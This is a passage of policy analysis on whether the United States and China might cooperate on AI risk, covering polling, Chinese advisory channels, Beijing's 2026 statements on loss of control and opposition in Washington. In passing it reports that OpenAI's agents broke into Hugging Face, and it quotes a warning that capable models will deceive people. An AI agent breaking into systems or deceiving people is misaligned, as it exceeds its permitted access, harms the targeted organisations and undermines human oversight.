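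Fear of the authorities is a more serious problem than sampling. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared direct questions with list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). In a list experiment, researchers give everyone a few harmless statements and add a sensitive one for a random half. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks of the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Support for the Communist Party was above 90 per cent when the researchers asked directly and between 50 and 70 per cent when they used lists.

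Chinese respondents may answer more honestly about AI than about the Party, because AI is a less dangerous subject, but they may still give the official view when a question concerns the United States. In a 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, 41 per cent of Chinese respondents and 78 per cent of Americans agreed that China wants to play a dominant role in the world, according to the Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*. Beijing has always denied seeking dominance, so disagreeing is the safe answer for a Chinese respondent, and the share who actually believe it could be higher than 41 per cent.

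### How opinion could reach foreign policy

The 2026 midterms offer little sign that voters elected different people because of AI or China. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). This was the only good news for Republicans in the poll. By October, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so any advantage Republicans still had on AI did not prevent their defeat.

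Data centres were an issue in several important races, but a voter's opposition to a data centre near her home doesn't show how she wants the winner to deal with China.

AI could become a stronger election issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 65 per cent thought there was too little regulation of AI, and that the parties were much less divided on this than on immigration or the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach. A party might win those rewards by regulating American companies, without mentioning China.

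Politicians also try to guess what would anger voters later, including voters who have no opinion yet. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), V. O. Key called the opinion they are trying to anticipate "latent opinion". Concern about it can make a president more cautious about dealing with a rival. Lyndon Johnson told his biographer Doris Kearns that he feared the political consequences of losing Vietnam, remembering how Harry Truman's opponents had blamed him for losing China to communism. A president considering a mutual pause in AI development could similarly fear attack advertisements if China cheated.

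Officials read polls but don't always use them to choose policy. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians mostly use polls to find attractive words for what they already want to do. Reagan's aides proposed something similar when they advised him to adopt "freeze language". A president who learned that eight in ten Americans want human control of AI could call for it in speeches without offering Beijing anything.

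### Why studies of influence disagree

The best-known evidence against public influence is *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005) by Jacobs and Benjamin Page. Every four years from 1974 to 2002, the Chicago Council asked similar questions of ordinary Americans and of leaders in government, business, trade unions and research. Jacobs and Page used the answers to see whose views best predicted those of government officials. They compared the groups' views in the same year, and also checked whether a group's views in one survey predicted officials' views in a later one.

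Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence. Experts came next, although business may have influenced them too, and trade unions had a smaller effect. The public had considerably less influence, except under certain conditions.

Two decades earlier, Page had found more evidence of public influence on policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), he and Shapiro examined 357 large changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Unlike Jacobs and Page's later study, theirs did not compare the public with business leaders and experts, so these groups may have been responsible for some of the public's apparent influence.

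Both studies look for patterns in the past, so they can't easily separate leaders following public opinion from leaders shaping it. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described an imaginary crisis to members of the Israeli parliament, telling some that the public favoured using force and others that the public opposed it. Legislators were more willing to use force when they believed the public supported it, and they expected serious political damage if they ignored voters.

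The same researchers also studied voting by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between imaginary parties or candidates whose policies and personal traits varied at random. Security policy affected these choices about as much as economic policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran an experiment on a subject closer to China. For *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022), they gave a random group of British members of parliament information about public opinion on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea, then asked both this group and other members for their own views on it. The information changed legislators' preferences. The Israeli parliament has 120 seats and the House of Commons 650, so neither team could recruit a large sample, and their estimates of the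 effect's size are rough.

The experiments and the 2005 study conflict less than they seem to. An experimenter tells a legislator exactly what the public thinks about one decision, while a real official also hears from lobbyists and colleagues and may never see a poll on the subject. War is also an unusually visible issue, whereas the Chicago Council's surveys covered many that voters hardly noticed. The legislators in the experiments gave their answers privately and gave up nothing by saying they would follow public opinion. Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment measured actual votes, which makes it more likely that legislators would act on such answers, but it concerned a state budget.

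On AI and China, most of the conditions for strong public influence on policy are missing. Legislators can't easily learn what voters want, because rewording a poll question can turn a large majority into a small one, and they have little reason to fear losing votes over an issue that few people vote on. The businesses with the most at stake, chipmakers and AI developers, have their own experts and constant access to officials. Republican legislators who did look to their party's voters for guidance would find that six in ten want the United States to act independently.

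Trump may have more freedom to make an agreement with China than his party's legislators. For *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge imaginary presidents who made peaceful gestures to a rival. Respondents had more confidence in the gesture when the president had a hawkish reputation, and the hawk kept this advantage even if the gesture failed. A president known for confronting China could therefore probably sign a limited AI agreement without losing many votes. Polls suggest that the public would accept such an agreement but is putting little pressure on Trump to sign one.

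## How outside advice reaches decisions in Beijing

Chinese citizens can put even less pressure on Xi Jinping than American voters put on Trump. They can't vote him out, and they could be imprisoned for organising against his security policy. Outsiders influence policy in Beijing mostly as advisers whom the state has appointed or at least approved.

### Why nobody campaigns on security

Chinese law makes independent campaigning almost impossible. Marchers need police permission, and a non-profit usually needs an official sponsor before it can register. Since 2017 foreign non-profits have also had to register with the police, and the law forbids them from taking part in politics. PauseAI's branches in the West teach volunteers to lobby officials, but PauseAI could not legally open a branch in Beijing to do the same.

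Protest can still work on local matters. In 2007 thousands of people in Xiamen marched against a chemical plant planned near their homes, and the authorities moved it elsewhere. But anyone who marched against China's new missile silos would be challenging the Party leadership on national security.

AI is a less dangerous subject to discuss in public. Some Chinese scientists say openly that it might wipe out humanity, but they generally address the world rather than their own government, and they don't try to organise the public.

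Scientists are more likely to persuade China's leaders by writing to them privately than by appealing publicly. In March 1986 four senior scientists, including the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China was falling behind in advanced technology. Deng trusted them and approved their proposal within two days, though only the four had signed it. It became the 863 Program, which paid for high-technology research for the next three decades.

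### The approved channels

Most advice still reaches leaders in writing. Universities, state institutes and the Xinhua news agency produce internal reports, or *neican*, which only officials may read. A leader who likes a report may write a comment on it that tells a ministry to act. Scholars prize these comments, and some universities reward those who receive them, so scholars have a reason to write what leaders want to hear. Because the reports and comments are secret, outsiders rarely see the best evidence of who influenced whom.

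State institutes have the easiest access. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Liu Chong works, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Liu has taken part in the nuclear dialogue and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI, so what he hears from Americans could reach the minister directly.

Ministries also appoint committees of experts to draft texts. In 2019 the science ministry set up a national committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing.

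Several times a year the Politburo, made up of the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, holds a study session where an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion. According to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology spoke on 30 January 2026 and offered recommendations. Two officials from his academy had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement on AI safety six months earlier, so its demands were at least familiar there. But Yu's subject was the industries of the future, and the official summary's only reference to risk is that China must "guard against related risks".

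Xi also uses the sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants, as Paul Triolo points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session, the first on AI since 2018. A lecture may therefore follow a decision instead of prompting one. Zheng Nanning gave the April 2025 lecture. Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes him as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and takes the choice as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of AI.

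The advisers get material from approved exchanges with foreigners. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions of AI since 2023, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Johnston found that earlier exchanges like these helped produce China's arms control specialists, who then advised the leadership on the test ban.

### The people in between

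The Chinese experts American campaigners meet most often are Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. On 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), they joined a discussion on Capitol Hill by video at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, and American critics attacked him for inviting them. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript.

Xue runs Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. He told Sanders that international efforts on AI risk were "fragmented" and that it was inaccurate to speak of a race between the two countries. He wanted "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together to develop safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks, according to his institute's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*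 (2026). He defended China's own rules as quick and adaptable, though with "weaknesses and problems here and there". He is expected to explain the government's policy as well as advise on it. In July he appeared on state television and praised the questions Xi had just raised about AI as "precisely the issues" researchers should study, according to CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University.

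Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. He told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical method for doing it. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe, citing the limits Gödel and Turing found in mathematics. His institute has catalogued 94 classes of threat from AI and found a human precedent for every one, since models learn from records of human behaviour. But he disagreed with a fellow panellist, David Krueger, about the long run, because he thinks a superintelligence could be "super altruistic" if people first learn to treat other species better.

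Andrew Yao has more prestige than either. He gave up his American citizenship after moving to Tsinghua, and Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in June 2024. A year later Yao warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to restrict AI and chose quotations that suggest China might agree, so the compilation is a better guide to what Chinese figures have said than to how typical their views are.

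All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and other governments have set up. It links existing Chinese institutes and has no power to regulate anyone. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but Singer was already writing about it that spring.)

Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western advocacy group on AI risk. It publishes an annual report on AI safety in China and explains Chinese policy to foreigners. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work and has to work with Chinese companies and officials, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for engaging them. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, preventing misuse by terrorists, and holding low-level government talks on technical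 details.

### Human control, from the experts to Xi

Chinese experts and officials have written for years that people must stay in control of AI. Their public texts show when the wording changed and, in two cases, who helped write it.

| Date | Text | Author | Words on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Summary of a Politburo study session | Party leadership | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
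| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing research institutions, with Zeng | Improve controllability; study the risks of superintelligence |
| June 2019 | National governance principles | Expert committee under Xue, with Zeng | AI should be controllable; study the risks of "more advanced" AI |
| September 2021 | National ethical norms | The same committee | People may halt an AI system at any time; AI stays "always under human control" |
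| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign Ministry | AI "always remains under human control" |
| April 2025 | Summary of a Politburo study session | Party leadership | "Safe, reliable and controllable"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Speech in Shanghai | Xi | AI "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |

The best testimony comes from Xue, who told Sanders that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee behind the governance principles. Two years after those principles, the committee wrote that AI must always be under human control. The Foreign Ministry used almost the same words in 2023, and Xi did in 2026. That sequence suggests the experts supplied the wording.

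It doesn't show that they supplied the idea. Leaders were already asking for controllable AI in 2018, before the committee existed. The committee also worked for a ministry, so an official could have written the sentence. The evidence ends after 2021, because no draft, internal report or memoir explains why the Foreign Ministry chose the phrase or who put it in Xi's speech.

Some of the experts' concerns were missing from later national statements. The Beijing principles of May 2019 referred to superintelligence, but the national principles issued a month later referred only vaguely to more advanced AI. Xi did not mention superintelligence in his 2026 speech either.

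Another apparent match occurred at the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, when Zeng said that AI might cause human extinction and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang had presumably already prepared his speech, and the 2021 norms had already said that people may halt an AI system, so he may not have got the point from Zeng.

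In the 2025 DigiChina forum, Singer argues that when Xi said AI could be a "global public good", he borrowed the term from the scientists' 2024 Venice statement. The timing fits, but Xi had already used the term for Chinese vaccines in 2020. The scientists had applied it to AI *safety*, whereas Xi applied it to AI itself. He was promising to share the technology with poorer countries, not asking countries to restrain it.

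"Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy too. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In April 2025 Xi demanded chips and software that were "independent and controllable", by which he meant free of American interference. When a Chinese official calls for controllable AI, foreign campaigners therefore can't assume that the official is worried about AI escaping human control.

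### What Beijing said in 2026

That ambiguity makes it notable that Chinese leaders began to speak of *losing* control in the summer of 2026. On 24 June, Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos* in Hürriyet Daily News. CBS News attributes a June warning to Xi, but is probably referring to this speech by Li.

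On 8 July, Xi himself warned scientists in Beijing that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats this as a sharper tone than before. His main message that day was that scientists should turn research into products faster, as People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026) shows.

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The official text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He spoke a few days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted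 him. In the same passage on security, he told countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls.

The speech also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 of those countries a weather-warning system. These offers could win China goodwill in poorer countries, but they would not limit what any developer builds. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, calls the organisation a bid to compete with Washington over global AI governance, and wants to see more countries join before she believes it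 is working.

In September the official tone towards American warnings hardened. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the 14th a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering" would only hamper global governance. He was answering a journalist who had asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*, so he was rejecting the idea of a Chinese threat at least as much as the idea that AI itself is dangerous.

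That same weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published his own warning about AI in a state magazine. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), he listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. Mint reports that he was also worried about deepfakes of senior officials, espionage, automated cyberattacks and the military use of AI. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of danger.

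### Why a slowdown looks like containment

Many in China read American appeals for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead, and they had good reason to read the appeal that prompted Guo's reply that way. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a "speed limit" agreed with China. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and opposed selling China advanced chips. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei was trying "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called his plan to contain China an "unrealistic delusion".

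After years of export controls, Chinese officials were already prepared to think this way. In January 2026 Washington began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, provided that the US government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and concludes that Washington still wanted to stop China from catching up. On 9 September, in a dispute over distillation (training one model on another's answers), China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

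Chinese companies also see less to gain from a slowdown. American developers fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI too, but they have fewer chips and think such rapid self-improvement is a long way off, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings. A pause would take away a chance to catch up, in exchange for protection from a danger they don't expect soon.

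Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends on its design. Suppose American models are six months ahead. If both countries froze the computing power available to developers, the Americans would keep their advantage in chips. If both agreed not to go beyond what the best American models can already do, Chinese developers could close the gap in about six months. Few people who publicly call for a slowdown specify which design they mean, so Chinese readers can easily assume they mean a freeze on computing power. An advocate who wanted Beijing to listen could propose the limit on capabilities, but would then have to defend it in Washington.

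Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, also warned before the autumn meetings that AI safety talks might become another way to contain China, The Korea Times reports. Beijing had already agreed in May to hold such talks, so officials evidently thought the risk was worth taking.

### How seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk

Analysts disagree about whether the new language reflects real concern. Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Beijing worries mainly about political and social risks. Its rules cover chatbot answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, labels on AI-generated content, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. Developers must register most new public models and put them through tests. Chan doesn't see Chinese leaders or company founders warning, as Sam Altman did in 2015, that superhuman AI may be the greatest threat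 to humanity's existence.

Chan acknowledges "limited signs" of change. Officials warned users about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that could leak their data. State media widely covered the Hugging Face breach, and a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, cited such incidents when he spoke of "extreme loss of control".

Others give these signs more weight. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points out that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech, but in July Xi put it near the front and distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones. She thinks leaders could ignore the dangers of frontier AI while Chinese models lagged, but not now that those models are close to the best. Concordia AI finds that official concern has shifted from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take. It also counted about 60 per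 cent more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Kevin Xu, who founded an American technology hedge fund, goes furthest. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), he sees "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety.

Chan's evidence is better on what the government enforces, because companies have to obey the rules he describes. But officials wrote many of those rules before AI agents could break into other companies' systems, so the rules may not reflect what leaders think now. Chan also overlooks the head of Zhipu AI and a co-founder of Stepfun, who have both signed the scientists' statements on extreme risks, although neither is known for warning about those risks on his own.

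The evidence on the other side consists mostly of speeches and research. Speeches show that the leaders' vocabulary has changed, which matters because Chinese officials study every phrase, but Xi gave up nothing by using new words. The growth in papers shows what scientists are working on, as does a July 2026 report on the risks of the "age of superintelligence" by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan. The report's expert advisers included a specialist from a state institute that writes technical standards. None of this shows that a minister shares the scientists' fears. Arcesati, who noticed Xi's new phrase, still finds it unclear whether he is worried about AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. She cites an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, that seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

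Chen's essay fits Chan's view best. Chen, a minister writing about AI for Chinese readers, gave most prominence to the Party's hold on power. He also took cyberattacks seriously, but as something foreign enemies might carry out with American models. Both governments still have a reason to keep such tools away from criminals and terrorists. Chan would have each side acknowledge how the other sees the risks of AI before they look for shared interests like this one.

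New rules would be stronger evidence than new speeches. Schaefer expects the government to require more testing of models' capabilities before release. According to Concordia, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their models over the past year. If Beijing required all ten to test for loss of control, Chan's position would be much harder to defend. Media reports suggest that limits on the release of open models may be coming, but these would be weaker evidence because Beijing also wants to stop its technology from leaking abroad.

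## Opposition to cooperation in the United States

American opponents of an AI slowdown think it would give up the US lead, while Chinese officials tend to think it would protect that lead. Some opponents in Washington also object to milder forms of cooperation, such as public meetings with Chinese scientists, but few reject all contact.

### How much contact opponents would accept

The strongest opponents want almost no joint work with China on AI. Senator Josh Hawley's failed 2025 bill would have banned joint research, even on safety. *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, describes the case for international cooperation on AI risk as part of a worldview that promotes "unilateral disarmament".

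A more influential group accepts narrow talks between governments but rejects limits on how fast American companies build AI. Its best-known member is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month, he said that some things "may be in our common interest", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He thought the governments might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI, but he expected limited results. By September he was calling public fear of AI "a panic" and arguing against a pause, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

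Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar position. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote him as "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" with China. The administration had by then flatly rejected a slowdown.

Some people who want more action on AI risk use nearly the same language. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. He said Washington must talk to Beijing "from a position of strength", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*. An advocate who asks only for technical talks therefore faces much less opposition than one who asks for a mutual pause.

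### Cheating and verification

Sacks's main objection to a binding agreement is that China could break it and no one could prove it. In September, he contrasted AI with Cold War arms control, saying that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

China would also have a better chance than the United States of hiding a violation. If an American company broke a pause, its employees could tell journalists or Congress, and more than a thousand AI workers have already signed an open letter about the pace of development. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret government project could go to prison.

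China's record on hacking strengthens this argument. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. Such attacks seemed to decline for a while, but in 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing commercial secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had broken its promise, which China denied.

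Advocates reply that training the most capable models requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Satellites could find the buildings and inspectors could count the chips. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were doing, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of fewer chips. No two rival governments have tried such a system. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, nevertheless wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Senator Van Hollen's group and the employees who signed the July letter also asked for work on the technical methods a deal would need.

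Sacks is right that nobody could reliably verify a pause today. That is a good reason not to sign one yet, but also a reason to fund research on verification. Negotiators can choose terms that are easier to check, as they did in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. Some agreements are also useful without verification. If Beijing failed to report an AI incident through an agreed channel, Washington would know no less than it does now. Sacks seems to accept this, because he cited the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a success, although neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

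### Losing the lead

Trump often says that the nation that leads in AI "wins". On 13 September, CNN's Jake Tapper asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about regulating AI, and Johnson answered that "China will overlap us" (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

This argument is stronger if the American lead is small. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the United States paused for a year while China continued at the same pace, China would finish the year three to six months ahead. If AI had by then begun to speed up AI research, the United States might never catch up.

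Politicians also worry about what China would do with a lead in AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants free markets and free speech to drive AI (Bolt 2026, *Ted Cruz*). Sacks argues that if America falls behind, other countries will build on Chinese models that censor and rewrite history. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (Homeland Security Newswire, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Democrats make this argument too. Chuck Schumer has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere".

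Johnson and Cruz were objecting to American rules, however, and advocates of an agreement want China to accept limits as well. A freeze on computing power would preserve the American advantage, so the argument that the United States would lose its lead works only if China cheats. The argument is stronger against a ceiling on what models can do, because China could then catch up without breaking the rules.

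Casar also defends an American pause that begins before any treaty. He argues that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so a pause would "slow China down as well". This is only partly convincing, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy but could still close the existing gap and then advance through their own research. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that China is closing the gap, but that too much American regulation is not the reason.

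These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether losing control of AI or losing the lead to China is the greater danger. Casar compares the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where the winner is the first to fall off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI has goals that don't fully match those of its makers. People who think loss of control is very unlikely have little reason to risk the American lead, even for a well-designed agreement, but being first has little value to anyone who thinks loss of control is likely.

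Sacks has not applied the argument about America's lead consistently. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, he told them to "go ahead" and do so voluntarily, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He also said that their companies set the frontier, so a slowdown by them would reduce America's lead whether or not the government required it. He may have expected them not to slow down, since he suspected them of seeking regulation that would protect their own position.

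### Chips as the price of talks

China has long wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Opponents of cooperation fear that regular AI talks would give Beijing a way to press this demand. American officials would want the talks to continue, so Beijing could threaten to walk out whenever Washington planned a new restriction. This fear is reasonable, because China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

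Washington has also shown it will bargain over export controls. In November 2025 it suspended, for one year, a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In return, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Chinese negotiators could treat this bargain as a precedent, although it did not concern AI safety.

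Advocates reply that the two governments can keep cooperation on AI risk separate from chip controls. In September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, and chip controls stayed out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Amodei wants both cooperation and tight chip controls. Singer favours shared testing methods but rejects trading chips for Chinese promises. The reply works well for technical talks, which require few concessions from Beijing. A mutual pause would require much larger ones, and Beijing would probably ask for chips in return.

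So far, though, the pressure to sell chips to China has come mainly from business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation to Beijing in May. When Bessent was asked there about reports that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, he said there had been "a lot of back and forth" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

### Chinese voices in American politics

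The remaining argument is about who takes part in the debate. A Chinese expert can address American politicians only if the Chinese government at least tolerates it, and his listeners can't easily tell his own opinion from the official one. Americans have no similar opportunity to urge China's legislature to slow Chinese AI. Even if every Chinese guest is sincere, Beijing can benefit by letting only people with convenient opinions speak. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that Americans should debate the harms of AI but says they shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" to do it, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

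Advocates can reply that listeners who know who employs a speaker can judge the argument for themselves. Some Chinese experts who speak abroad also disagree with their government. Zeng Yi, for example, has signed calls for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, neither of which is Chinese policy. But selection is still a problem, because Americans never hear from the experts who stay silent.

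### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol called "The Existential Threat of AI". His guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped found the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined by video from China. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

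Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) has the fullest account of the 75-minute event. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. All four guests agreed that prominent warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, were not exaggerated. Tegmark thought the chance that unregulated AI would cause civilisation to collapse was probably "a lot higher than 20%". He said it made "absolutely no sense" to use China as an excuse for chatbots that harm children. Krueger said the field was in "acute crisis" after governments had mostly ignored three years of warnings. He thought companies could build superintelligence within five years.

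Xue's requests were more modest. Besides joint safety research, he wanted the two countries to help others that lack access to AI.

Critics attacked the event before it began. Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that the investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore. He wrote that Sanders wanted to give the same government "a seat at the table".

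Some of the criticism was about a separate bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called this moratorium "idiocy" and said it would help China. Fox News quoted him in its article on the panel, so readers could easily have concluded that the Chinese guests supported the bill. Neither guest mentions it in Broadband Breakfast's account of the panel.

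The critics were right that both men have official roles, but they offered no direct evidence for their accusation that the men spoke on the government's instructions. Stoll also reports links between Tsinghua University and Chinese hacking, including an attack on networks in Alaska in 2018, but does not connect Xue to any of it. The Dossier claimed that Sanders, the Chinese guests and Steve Bannon all wanted to bring American technology to "a grinding halt", but Xue had not asked for that.

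Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all contact is disloyal, but a weaker one to Bessent. Trump meets Xi as America's negotiator, whereas Sanders was inviting Chinese advisers into a debate about American policy.

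Coverage depended heavily on the outlet. Axios presented the event as a break with both parties. Responsible Statecraft, whose publisher favours diplomacy over military power, called Sanders the only prominent politician asking for serious international cooperation on the danger. The conservative outlets Fox News and the Daily Wire published their articles before the event, when they could discuss only the guest list.

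### The cost of appearing with Chinese experts

Two weeks after the panel, Bessent told CNBC in Beijing that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking", which he said was possible because the United States was "in the lead". On 9 September, he was still warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days later, he offered China the incident alert system.

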